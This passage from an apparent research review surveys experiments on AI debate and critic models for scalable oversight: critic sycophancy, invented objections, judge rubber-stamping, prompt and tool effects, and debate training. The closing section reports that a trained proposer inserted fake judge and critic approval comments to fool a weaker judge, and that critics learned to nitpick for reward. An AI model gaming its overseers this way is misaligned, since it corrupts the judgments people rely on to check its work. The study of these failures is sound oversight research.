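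The experiment doesn't measure a pure default either, because its instructions encouraged both agreement and scrutiny, and nobody measured the net effect. The instructions for the code problems described the exercise as a collaborative review and told the critic to agree "if the solution is reasonable". They warned that the critic would lose by disagreeing with an answer the judge found correct, and also that both participants could lose if it failed to identify a wrong one. Other instructions told critics to list difficult test cases and work through them.

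### Critics that invent errors

Some critics made up objections, which a model inclined only to agree would not do. On code, critics wrongly rejected correct programs in 3% to 11% of all debates. Such rejections made up 45% of the smaller Qwen model's errors.

One critic simulated a correct program by hand but left out the line that reduces a counter at the end of each step. It concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the missing line, but the critic repeated the faulty simulation. In a puzzle debate, a critic worked out the right rule and the right grid, then misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7 and objected that the colour was illegal. It maintained this objection even after the proposer quoted the row again.

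Critics could not change their declared position during the debate, so these cases don't show whether they would have withdrawn if allowed to. But they were free to correct the mistaken simulation or the misread number. Their behaviour is hard to describe as excessive agreement with the proposer.

Invented errors were much rarer on the puzzles, at 1% to 2% of debates. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false rule is hard to defend when several example grids contradict it, while a false account of what a program does can convince anyone who doesn't run the program. If so, the rate of false objections depends on how easily someone can expose them, as well as on the critic's readiness to disagree.

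### When an objection helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer to the judge with no critic. They also tested judges that saw only the answer. The scores below are macro-F1 percentages for telling correct answers from wrong ones. The last column is calculated from the critics' verdicts.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate | Critic's own verdicts |
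|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 72 | 77 | 91 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62 | 62 | 77 | 74 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 66 | 69 | 83 | 86 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 79 | 78 | 79 | 73 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 73 | 74 | 74 | 74 |

Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points over consultancy for the first three pairings and made no significant difference for the other two. In those two, the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about 3 to 5 points.

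The improvement came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. In the three pairings that improved, false acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points as a share of all verdicts. Most answers were correct, so the drop was larger as a share of wrong answers. The Qwen3.5-35B judge accepted about 61% of the wrong programs after consultancy and 33% after debate, and the Claude judge accepted about 70% of the wrong grids after consultancy and 47% after debate. Rejections of correct answers hardly changed.

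One programming task was to build a tree, a branching structure of connected nodes, whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. A node's subtree consists of the node and everything that hangs from it. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5: the root counts 3 and two separate leaves count 1 each. The proposer's program also accepted totals of 3 and 4. Without a critic, the judge retraced the examples supplied with the problem and one trivial case, and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the minimum, the judge wrote a new test, found the failure and rejected the program.

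Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's objection instead of just summarising it.

The table supports the first condition. In the three pairings that gained, the critic itself scored 12 to 20 points higher than the judge that saw only the answer, and debate brought the judge roughly to the critic's level. The gpt-oss critic scored below its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic scored about the same as its judge, so neither had much to contribute. Being better at checking answers than at producing them wasn't enough, because that was true of the models in all five pairings.

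Debate's gain over consultancy also shrank as expected, from 14 points to 3, when Elasky and colleagues gave the Qwen3.5-122B debates to a judge the same size as the debaters. The score after debate stayed at about 84, while the score after consultancy rose from 69 to 81. Simpler instructions for the original, smaller judge also improved consultancy and cut the gain to 7 points. Part of debate's apparent benefit can therefore come from using a weak or badly instructed judge in the baseline.

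### Do judges check what the critic says?

To test the second condition, the Claude Opus model that classified the critics also read judges' correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had checked the answer itself. In the three pairings that gained, judges had done so in 78% to 100% of these verdicts, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge checked the answer in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. For Qwen3-4B, the smallest judge, the rate was 61% to 67% without a critic and 25% to 53% with one.

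In one debate judged by gpt-oss, the proposer's program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the right answer was 1. The critic named this input but misstated what the program would print. The judge then wrote out a table in which the program printed 1 because of a special rule for 0, though the program had no such rule. The judge rejected the objection with a stated confidence of 0.99.

This judge has a low j, which the first section defines as the probability of crediting a true objection. A more adversarial critic would not have helped here, because the critic had already made the objection that mattered.

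Both pairings that did not gain failed both conditions, so the experiment can't show whether each condition is necessary. A gpt-oss judge that checked every objection might still not have gained, because its critic was the poorer classifier. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

Successful judges may also rely on the critic more than the checking rates suggest. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Part of that difference probably arises because problems that mislead the critic are also harder for the judge. Even so, Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" to a large extent, despite instructions to check for themselves. A judge that copies a better critic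 becomes more accurate, but it also accepts the wrong answers that the critic endorses.

The later work adds mathematics, which brings the total to eight combinations of model and subject. Debate beat consultancy in five. In one of the new successes, with gpt-oss, the judge scored 75 after debate and 68 after consultancy. But the same judge also scored 75 when it saw only the answer, so debate avoided the harm done by one-sided advocacy without improving on the judge's score alone.

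A reader commenting on that work objected that macro-F1 can favour a judge that accepts and rejects in more equal numbers, even if its decisions are no better. Elasky and colleagues responded with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. On that measure, the three original gains are still 13 to 14 points. The reader also objected that the protocol is a "scaffolded grader" (a model with a procedure built around it to help it mark answers) rather than adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it is not adversarial. They also did not train the models on the outcome, so no constant-sum reward shaped the critics' behaviour.

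### Rebuttals added nothing measurable

Elasky and colleagues also ran a shorter version in which the judge saw the answer and the critic's opening statement but none of the later speeches. For the three pairings that gained, the scores were statistically indistinguishable from the full debate's and the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases, so almost all the benefit came from one independent critique.

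Rebuttals did change the smallest judge's verdicts, but they didn't make them more accurate. They moved 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection. The rebuttals apparently made this judge more willing to accept answers in general.

In the original theory, rebuttals narrow a dispute that is too large for the judge to read. The judge here could read the whole answer, so this result is weak evidence about the value of rebuttals in that theory. It also does not show whether critics concede under pressure, because they could not change position.

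### Groups that discuss until they agree

Conceding is easier to study in group discussions, where models answer a question, read one another's answers and may change their own. Researchers also call this debate, but the models are trying to find the right answer together, and none wins by exposing an error. These studies can show whether models tend to give way, but they don't test the adversarial scheme.

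Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, define sycophancy in these groups as excessive agreement with another model, in which harmony takes priority over the task. They measured it in three ways:

- The disagreement collapse rate covers discussions that begin in disagreement with at least one correct answer. It is the share that do not end with every model correct or, if there is a judge, with the judge choosing the correct answer.
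- The negative agreement rate is how often a model abandons a correct answer during a disagreement.
- The sycophancy score, from 0 to 100, is another model's rating of how far an answer echoes the others without independent reasoning.

Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B were tested on multiple-choice questions about common sense and academic subjects. In discussions between two models, the collapse rate was 80% to 86% on common-sense questions and 55% to 63% on academic ones. Adding a judge that had to pick one of the answers reduced the rate to 36% to 46%.

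A pair that keeps disagreeing to the end also counts as a collapse, so the high figures do not mean that models gave way in 80% of disagreements. Two models that never changed their answers would score as badly as two sycophantic ones. The negative agreement rate is closer to what we want to know. Across settings, it correlated at 0.90 with the sycophancy score, which Yao and colleagues take as evidence that models abandon correct answers through superficial agreement. But the two measures overlap, since the rater was told to look for models that change their answers to match others. A model that can't tell which argument is better might also repeat the other model's reasoning and get a high sycophancy score.

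Yao and colleagues then gave the models personas on an eight-point scale. The scale ran from a "peacemaker", which had to please the other models even if that meant being less accurate, to a "troublemaker", which had to put accuracy first even if that meant disagreeing. The troublemaker had no instruction to oppose the others, so it was more independent than adversarial.

| Pair, on common-sense questions | Without personas | Worst combination | Best combination |
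|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Qwen | 83.6% | 82.0% | 83.9% |
| Qwen and Llama | 81.0% | 79.0% | 82.1% |

Two peacemakers gave the worst result for the pair of Qwens. Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers and troublemakers because models that are too independent may not adopt another model's correct answer, but the evidence for mixing is thin. The best combinations gained about a point or less, and choosing the best of 45 or 81 combinations on the same questions could produce a gain that small by chance. For Qwen and Llama, the best combination was two troublemakers. The results are better evidence that instructions to please others do harm than that a particular mixture helps.

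### When discussion makes answers worse

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which are all small models by current standards. Each group answered a question, discussed it for two rounds and took a majority vote. On common-sense questions, all ten combinations of models did worse after discussion than in a vote on their initial answers. The largest fall was on general-knowledge questions, where a group of one Llama and two Mistral models went from 40% correct to 28%. On school mathematics, six of the ten groups improved.

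When models changed their answers, they moved from correct to incorrect more often than the reverse. That alone does not necessarily indicate sycophancy. If a model is right on 75 of 100 questions and changes 20 answers at random, about 15 correct answers will become wrong, while at most about 5 wrong ones can become correct. The drop in the groups' accuracy is stronger evidence that discussion did harm, since a group could have kept its initial vote.

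Models were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other model in the group agreed with it. This could be conformity, but being outnumbered is also a sensible reason for doubt. The instruction to use the other models' reasoning "as additional advice" encouraged such doubt.

Wynn and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by telling the models that they would earn a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. If models had known the right answer and given it up in order to agree, the number of harmful changes should have fallen. It didn't, and in many cases it rose. Wynn and colleagues conclude that sycophancy alone can't explain the failures, which also varied with the model and the task. Some of these models may have been unable to tell a good argument from a bad one. An imaginary reward may also be too weak to overcome a habit acquired in training.

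### Weaker AI judges and people

Debate needs a judge that changes its mind for good reasons. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people and AI models do this. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterward.

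People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, but it did not improve when a single model argued for one statement, whether true or false. Carro and colleagues tested AI judges both unmodified and with instructions that gave them a true or false belief about the topic. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Judge | No belief supplied: before → after | Belief supplied: before → after |
|---|---|---|
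| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 52% → 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90%* | 52% → 53% |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 54% → 61%* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 50% → 60%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 53% → 54% |

Three smaller open models did not improve significantly in any condition, and the accuracy of one, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72% to 48% when no belief was supplied. The paper's title is too sweeping for the larger models, because three of them improved in at least one condition. The comparison with people is uneven. Without a supplied belief, the larger models were already right at least 85% of the time, so they had much less to correct. When a false belief was supplied, a judge that kept to it may have been following its instructions. Still, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy with a false belief fell from 13% to 8% after debate, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on such a judge to recognise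 a true objection.

The debaters in this study could not choose to agree. As a precaution, Carro and colleagues required each to follow a consistent line of argument, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position. They did not measure how often this would have happened.

After a debate, panels of judges discussed their verdicts and could change their answers. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, and judges in the majority 8%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the rates were 54% and 5%. The model and the debates were the same in both conditions, so the minority judges' extra concessions probably came from the demand for agreement, not from a difference in ability.

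Minority judges did not reliably abandon wrong answers more often than correct ones. Without a required consensus, they abandoned a correct answer 26% of the time and a wrong one 18% of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, they abandoned correct answers 19% of the time and wrong ones 26% of the time. This reversal was uncertain with three judges but clear with seven. In the seven-judge panels, copies abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones (17% against 9%), while mixed panels abandoned wrong answers more often than correct ones (28% against 11%).

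A similar experiment on critics would let them withdraw an objection after the proposer replies, and would vary whether they are rewarded for winning or asked to reach agreement. The experimenters would need to know beforehand which objections are true, so that they could tell a critic that gives way from one that has been corrected. The effect of training would need a separate test, since a critic might concede early in training and stop once conceding lowers its reward.

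## Which instructions and roles make a critic find more?

The critics that were free to agree accepted 22% to 53% of wrong answers. A developer could try to lower those figures without training a model, by rewording the request, having a separate model do the criticism, supplying tools, or telling the critic to attack. Each change may also cause more false objections.

### Asking for verification instead of a review

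In a pilot for *ReviewerGPT?* (Liu and Shah, 2023), targeted questions worked better than a request for a review. Liu and Shah then asked GPT-4 to check the claims in 13 short papers, each with one inserted error, and gave it three attempts per prompt. It found 5 of the errors when it read the whole paper, 6 when the prompt also included a worked example, and 7 when it assessed the paper a few sentences at a time. Differences of one paper are too small to rank these prompts. GPT-4 also raised false alarms about 2 of the papers, but every paper contained an error, so the test can't show how often GPT-4 would flag an error in a correct paper.

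Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested the same idea on 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Each error contradicted something that remained in the text or figures. Two models that can read images, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed every paper with two prompts, which Alharbi summarises without quoting:

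- The natural prompt asked for an ordinary review, with a score, strengths, weaknesses and comments on the figures.
- The verification prompt added one sentence. It told the model to check numbers in the abstract against the results and tables, compare claims about figures with the images, and confirm that references to figures and tables matched their content.

| Critic | What it read | Errors found, natural prompt | Errors found, verification prompt |
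|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Text | 11% | 22% |
| | Text and figures | 6% | 16% |
| Pixtral-Large | Text | 18% | 25% |
| | Text and figures | 14% | 25% |
| Both | All conditions | 12.1% | 22.2% |

A one-sentence instruction raised the detection rate by 7 to 11 percentage points in every condition, though the critics still missed 78% of the errors. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, longer instructions raised Gemini's rate by 25 to 40 points. Both sets of instructions named kinds of error that the experimenters had planted, which may explain some of the gain.

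Nobody knows how the sentence affected false claims, because Alharbi used the verification prompt only on papers with planted errors, and used reviews of the clean papers only to study scores. Invented criticism was clearly possible, since half of the text-only reviews described figures the model had not seen. Pixtral-Large proposed the errors, reviewed the papers and decided which errors the reviews had caught. Alharbi rechecked 63 of those decisions and agreed with 92%.

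A model asked for an ordinary review can also praise a flaw. In one case from *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), the coding tool OpenCode reviewed a file of instructions for AI agents. The file mentioned a folder that did not exist, and OpenCode listed "Correct folder structure" among the file's good points.

A more specific request can misdirect the critic too. In a pilot for *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), reviewers were given a document and a Q&A with its author. When they were also prompted to verify the author's answers, they began criticising the answers instead of the document. In one case, three of four new findings were criticisms of the answers, all of them false positives by the study's scoring. Rewording the prompt prevented the worst cases, but further review still produced more false positives.

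### Adding a separate critic

*When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (Parmar, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) studied data cleaning, which means finding and correcting errors in tables. A proposer drafted an output, and a critic checked each item against the table and marked it to be kept, changed or dropped. The proposer then revised its output, for up to three rounds. There was no judge, so the proposer chose which criticisms to accept.

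In one task, the proposer had to list the cells that contained seeded errors, such as typos and missing values. With Claude 4 Sonnet in both roles, adding the critic raised F1 from 19.1 to 46.5. Recall rose from 17% to 44% and precision from 28% to 69%, so the pair found more errors and made fewer false claims. A majority vote over five independent attempts scored only 17.6, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gain.

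Other models gained less. Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek R1 improved by 7 to 8 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved by about 1 point under stricter formatting instructions. Without them, its measured gain was 31 points, but 87 of its 100 solo answers had scored zero because a program couldn't read their format.

Criticism made results worse when the proposer had to write a sequence of cleaning operations. The share of operations that referred to columns in the table fell by 1.6 points for Claude, 12.7 for Qwen, 12.9 for Gemini and 15.5 for DeepSeek. None of these drops was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, with 50 tasks per model, except Gemini, which had 20. In a later run with Claude on 84 tasks, the share fell by 7 points, a significant drop.

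Transcripts from Claude suggest why. The adversarial critic raised 23.5 points per task, and the proposer accepted 95% of them. About 52% of the operations the proposer added in response addressed problems that did not exist. The proposer agreed too readily, which is usually the worry about the critic in a debate.

### When does criticism do more good than harm?

Parmar and colleagues derive a condition from three probabilities. Let g be the share of items the proposer gets right at first, c the share the critic judges correctly, and r the probability that the proposer repairs a wrong item once the critic has caught it. Criticism improves the output when:

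(1 − g) × c × r > g × (1 − c)

The left side is the share of items that start out wrong and that the proposer fixes after the critic catches the error. The right side is the share that start out right but become wrong after the critic challenges them. The proposer's readiness to accept criticism multiplies both sides, so it affects the size of the change but not its direction.

Rearranging gives the accuracy the critic needs, c > g / (g + r(1 − g)). The table applies this to Parmar and colleagues' values of g and r for Claude.

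| Task | Right at first (g) | Repair probability (r) | Critic accuracy needed | Observed change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing cells with errors | 19% | About 1 | 19% | +27.4 |
| Repairing several cells | 21% | About 0.5 | 35% | +26.1 |
| Finding errors, second benchmark | 82% | About 1 | 82% | +2.0 (not significant) |
| Filling in a missing value | 76% | About 0.2 | 94% | −12.0 (not significant) |
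| Writing a cleaning workflow | 87% | About 0.2 | 97% | −1.6 (not significant) |

A mediocre critic can help a poor proposer, but a good proposer benefits only from an almost perfect critic, especially when errors are hard to repair. Criticism helped with repairing table cells, even though this means producing new values, because the critic could check each value against the table.

Parmar and colleagues say that the condition correctly predicts the direction of the effect on all their tasks and gives no false positives across 19 published comparisons. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because for most tasks they labelled c "high" or "low" instead of measuring it. For error detection they did use a number, but it was the pair's precision after debate, which is part of the result the condition should predict.

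The condition also assumes that a critic is as good at passing correct items as at catching wrong ones. Many critics aren't, as the false alarms on the graduate-level science set showed. With separate rates for detection (d) and false objections (f), the condition becomes (1 − g) × d × r > g × f. This resembles the earlier comparison of dj with fk, except that the proposer replaces the judge and accepts almost every objection, true or false.

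### Giving the critic tools

Parmar and colleagues then let the critic run code on the table. They also tried a proposer that accepted only criticisms citing specific evidence from the data. These are Claude's results on the workflow task:

| Arrangement | Operations on columns that exist |
|---|---|
| Proposer alone | 81.4% |
| Proposer alone, checking its own work with code | 80.1% |
| Separate critic without code | 74.3% |
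| Separate critic with code | 81.7% |
| Separate critic with code, and a proposer that demands evidence | 86.7% |

Code removed the harm the critic had done, and the demand for evidence then produced a gain of about 5 points over the proposer alone. The experiment supports demanding evidence more strongly than it supports using a separate critic. Parmar and colleagues conclude that a separate adversarial critic is essential, since the proposer gained nothing from checking its own work with the same tools, but only the last arrangement included the demand for evidence. Among the arrangements with code but no such demand, the separate critic was ahead by just 1.6 points.

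### Telling the critic to refute

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) used language models to look for defects in software and technical standards, then told other models to disprove each suspected defect. This is like rebutting objections on the proposer's side of a debate, so these critics should mainly help by reducing false objections.

The finished procedure has four stages:

1. One model argues that the defect is real and two argue that it isn't. The opponents see the claim but not the advocate's reasoning.
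2. Two advocates and three opponents repeat the exercise, with different amounts of background.
3. A test on the actual software has to confirm the defect.
4. A model from another company criticises what remains.

Over 31 days, the reviewers rejected about 79% of some 171 suspected defects. On two later projects that used the finished procedure, they rejected 25 of 30. The suspected defects they did not reject led to four official vulnerability reports and a number of accepted fixes, so the procedure did not reject every real defect. But the rejection rate does not measure accuracy, because nobody knows how many of the rejected defects were real.

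The reviewers wrongly rejected at least one real flaw. It was in lcms2, a software library, and every reviewer dismissed it because they thought an attacker would need to deliver a 174 MB file. A model told to argue for the flaw then triggered it with a 4.8 KB file, and the flaw received a vulnerability number. Agarwal did not measure how often such mistakes happened or test the system with individual components removed, so the contribution of the instruction to refute is unknown.

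In an earlier project, before tests were required, more than 80 agents, including adversarial reviewers, wrongly agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a serious flaw. All ten reviewers assigned to the claim confirmed it. The supposed flaw was a padding oracle, which lets an attacker decrypt a message by sending altered versions and observing how the program responds.

Another instance of the model, started without the earlier discussion, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The program returned the same value for both cases with a wrong key, so an attacker would learn nothing from that value. The agents had all assumed that correct padding meant the program had recovered the real key. But an altered message with correct padding yields a wrong key, which then fails a later check just as incorrect padding does.

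Telling a critic to attack a claim doesn't help if the critic shares the claim's false assumption. Agarwal cites research by Kim and colleagues in which pairs of models gave the same answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. Using reviewers from another company can reduce that overlap, and in this project they removed about five false claims that remained after earlier stages.

### Making the debate collaborative

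In *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue that competition itself makes debate worse at finding errors. They tested this on RealMistake, a set of answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 that contain natural errors. In competitive debates, they saw debaters misrepresent the task's requirements and make overconfident claims to win over the judge.

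In their collaborative version, two models first decide separately whether an answer contains an error. If they agree, that is the verdict. If they disagree, they debate for two rounds and a judge decides. Each debater still defends an assigned verdict, but its instructions call for "collaborative truth-seeking" and require it to:

- propose two to four tests that could settle the question, and apply them to both sides;
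- quote the requirements, with a program checking that the quotations are exact;
- state the opponent's strongest correct point;
- name one way its own argument could be wrong, and give its confidence.

Chen and colleagues report that collaborative debate beat competitive debate by 19% and single models by up to 4%. When GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B examined GPT-4's answers, the average F1 was 76 after collaborative debate, 61 after competitive debate and 75 for GPT-4o-mini alone. They emphasise F2, which gives more weight to recall. The F2 scores were 86 after collaborative debate, 57 after competitive debate and 82 for GPT-4o-mini alone.

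A critic can get a high F2 score by objecting to everything, as with F1 in the earlier comparison of critics. About 62% of the GPT-4 answers contain errors, so a program that always replied "error" would get an F1 of about 77 and an F2 of about 89, both higher than the collaborative debate's scores.

F1 and F2 together determine how often each system detected errors and raised false alarms. The table gives those rates for two of the three tasks, writing mathematics problems and deciding whether a question is answerable. Each task has 87 wrong answers and 53 sound ones.

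| System | Mathematics: wrong answers rejected | Mathematics: sound answers rejected | Answerability: wrong answers rejected | Answerability: sound answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 98% | 83% | 78% | 74% |
| With Llama 3.1, competitive | 66% | 51% | 39% | 26% |
| With Llama 3.1, collaborative | 100% | 91% | 90% | 79% |
| QwQ-32B alone | 87% | 32% | 53% | 30% |
| With DeepSeek-R1, competitive | 54% | 19% | 21% | 30% |
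| With DeepSeek-R1, collaborative | 94% | 32% | 67% | 38% |

For GPT-4o-mini and Llama, collaboration mostly produced more verdicts of "error", whether or not there was one. On mathematics, collaboration led to the rejection of all the wrong answers but also 48 of the 53 sound ones. Competitive debate produced a slightly larger gap between the rejection rates for wrong and sound answers, but these samples are too small to say which protocol better distinguished the two.

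Results from the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 support Chen and colleagues' argument much better. On mathematics, the collaborative pair found 40 percentage points more of the errors than the competitive pair did, but its false-alarm rate was also 13 points higher. On answerability, the competitive pair rejected sound answers more often than wrong ones. The collaborative pair also found more errors than QwQ did alone, with a false-alarm rate that was no higher on mathematics but 8 points higher on answerability.

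Chen and colleagues add a proof that collaboration is at least as good as competition, but the result follows mostly from their assumptions. They assume that competing debaters cancel out all the useful information in each other's statements, so the best judge ignores those statements. Irving and colleagues argue for debate on the opposite assumption, that lies are easier to refute than to maintain. Chen and colleagues also assume that collaborators choose the statements that help the judge most, whereas debate is meant for models that might work together to deceive the judge.

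Their results are therefore a reason for caution about competitive prompts when persuasive debaters can mislead the judge. The results don't address collusion, and the models weren't trained to win. Some of Elasky and colleagues' successful debates also used collaborative instructions.

### Tone, task, independence and evidence

Researchers often describe a critic as "adversarial" after changing several things about it at once.

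| Comparison | What changed |
|---|---|
| Alharbi: ordinary review or verification | The task |
| Parmar and colleagues: proposer alone or with a text-only critic | The task, independence from the author and, with some prompts, tone |
| Parmar and colleagues: critic without or with code | Access to evidence |
| Agarwal: attempts to refute suspected defects | All four, with no comparison group |
| Chen and colleagues: competitive or collaborative debate | Tone and the task |

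Parmar and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of tone. They tried six sets of instructions for the critic, including one that explicitly removed adversarial language. The figures are changes in points relative to the proposer working alone.

| Critic's instructions | Listing cells with errors | Writing a workflow | Filling in missing values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | +18.5 | −6.7 | −2.0 |
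| Adversarial language removed | +21.9* | −7.4 | −3.0 |
| Verify the facts | +12.3 | −2.9 | −1.5 |
| Constructive collaborator | +27.2* | −2.8 | −1.5 |
| Checklist | +12.6 | +1.2 | −10.5 |
| Minimal | +22.6* | +1.1 | −6.5 |

The results marked with asterisks come from only 20 tables, and some of the workflow figures also come from only 20 tasks. Removing the hostile language changed the results by about 3 points or less, and didn't consistently make them worse. Similarly, contrary personas in the earlier group discussions improved accuracy by about a point at most. The adversarial critic raised about eight times as many issues per workflow as the critic told to verify facts, but the workflows got worse.

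The content of the task mattered more. The checklist told the critic to confirm that a value appeared in the table, which makes sense when looking for errors. But missing values usually do not appear there, so the critic rejected 66% of the valid ones.

Independence can mean hiding the author's reasoning from the critic or hiding some of the evidence, and these have different effects. Agarwal cites work by Song in which a review in a fresh session did better than one in the session that produced the text. Parmar and colleagues gave the proposer only half of the table and had the critic check against different data. The critic wrongly rejected sound operations, and quality fell by 6 points, though this could be chance (p = 0.084). Replacing the role names with "Agent A" and "Agent B" made critics blunter, but the 2-point improvement could easily be chance.

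Of the four, evidence has the clearest support as a way to reduce false objections. Code raised the workflow score by about 7 points while the critic's adversarial role stayed the same, and a single test exposed the false claim about OpenSSL. These experiments changed only what the critic was told or given. Training could make critics behave alike even when their instructions are worded differently.

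## Which training makes a critic adversarial, and what does it cost?

A critic's reward can override its instructions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) told most of their critics to act as honest brokers and another to argue against whatever answer it read. After training, all the critics attacked answers in the same way, because each received a higher reward when the judge rejected the answer.

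What a critic learns depends on what it is rewarded for. CriticGPT, for example, was rewarded for writing critiques that human raters were likely to prefer. Other researchers have rewarded critics for defeating the proposer, reaching the right verdict, helping the proposer improve its answer, or naming an error that an outside check confirms.

### Rewarding the critic for winning

In the original debate game, the critic is rewarded for winning. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first evidence that such training makes judges more accurate, after an earlier attempt had found no significant improvement. The debaters had to defend assigned answers to reading-comprehension questions and could not concede even when their opponent was right, so the experiment couldn't show how a reward for winning changes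 a critic that is free to agree.

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a critic that could agree with the proposer. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both roles, with different prompts. The proposer solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and the critic reads the solution and replies. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acts as the judge and decides whether the final answer is right. The judge is not trained, and it votes eight times. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward is the remaining share, so if six of the eight votes go to the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

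The judge can solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The proposer starts slightly below that level but soon overtakes the judge, so a weaker model then supervises a stronger one. Kenton and colleagues knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress and to train one comparison model.

Without a critic, the proposer learned to exploit the judge (reward hacking) by inserting comments written as if by the judge or an approving critic. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these comments, and by 60% almost all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

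In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer answered 128, which assumes that letter 9 arrives straight after lunch. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 could also arrive later or have been typed in the morning. The proposer's solution included an imaginary critic who "can't find flaws", and the real judge accepted the solution.

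| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's reward, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's reward, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Reward from the true answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the top and bottom rows. Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy then held steady, whereas without a critic it fell after the peak. A developer without the right answers would not know when to stop training, so a method that keeps its gains is more useful than it looks from the 2 points alone.

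Those 2 points are also uncertain. They come from four runs with a critic and three without, and only one run used the true answers. Kenton and colleagues give a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. A proposer that learns more slowly may take longer to find the judge's weaknesses, even without a critic. A baseline trained equally slowly would show how much of the benefit comes from the critic.

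### From conceding to nitpicking

The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. The "Honest Broker" prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the answer. The "Incentive-Aligned" prompt told it never to suggest a solution was correct, and to direct the judge to the most doubtful step if it found no mistake. Training led to the same behaviour with either prompt, though only one run used the "Incentive-Aligned" prompt.

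This is the clearest evidence that training can remove a critic's tendency to agree. But it comes from a partly automated reading of transcripts, and Kenton and colleagues give no concession rates. It also doesn't show how many of the early concessions were to wrong answers, the failure that matters, rather than right ones.

The reward doesn't distinguish between the two cases, because the critic gets nothing for a concession that the judge accepts. The trained critic often pointed out steps that the proposer had really skipped or failed to justify, but it also complained about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether the numbers were real or complex. These nitpicks rarely won a majority of the judge's votes, but the critic could still get some reward for them. If a nitpick turns two of eight votes, the critic gets 0.25 even though the judge accepts the answer overall.

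Two published critiques show how similar true and false objections can sound. In one, the task was to find the smallest product of two sums of ratios, given that the two sums add up to 8. The proposer assumed the first sum could be as low as 3.62 and answered about 15.86, slightly below the true minimum of about 15.97. The critic objected that no numbers meeting the problem's conditions give a sum of 3.62. The judge confirmed this algebraically and rejected the answer.

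In another problem, the proposer correctly found the two values of x that make three logarithms a geometric sequence. The critic claimed that the proposer had contradicted itself when considering a first term of zero. The judge redid the algebra and dismissed the objection. Both critiques reported a "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase from the critic's instructions, so the judge could not use the critic's stated confidence to tell which objection was true.

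### Keeping the critic from exploiting the judge

In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques became much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. If a judge rejects nearly everything, the proposer earns almost the same reward for right and wrong answers, so training does little to favour right ones. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward for any excess. They think that debate training by default teaches players to exploit the judge, unless the designer restricts them.

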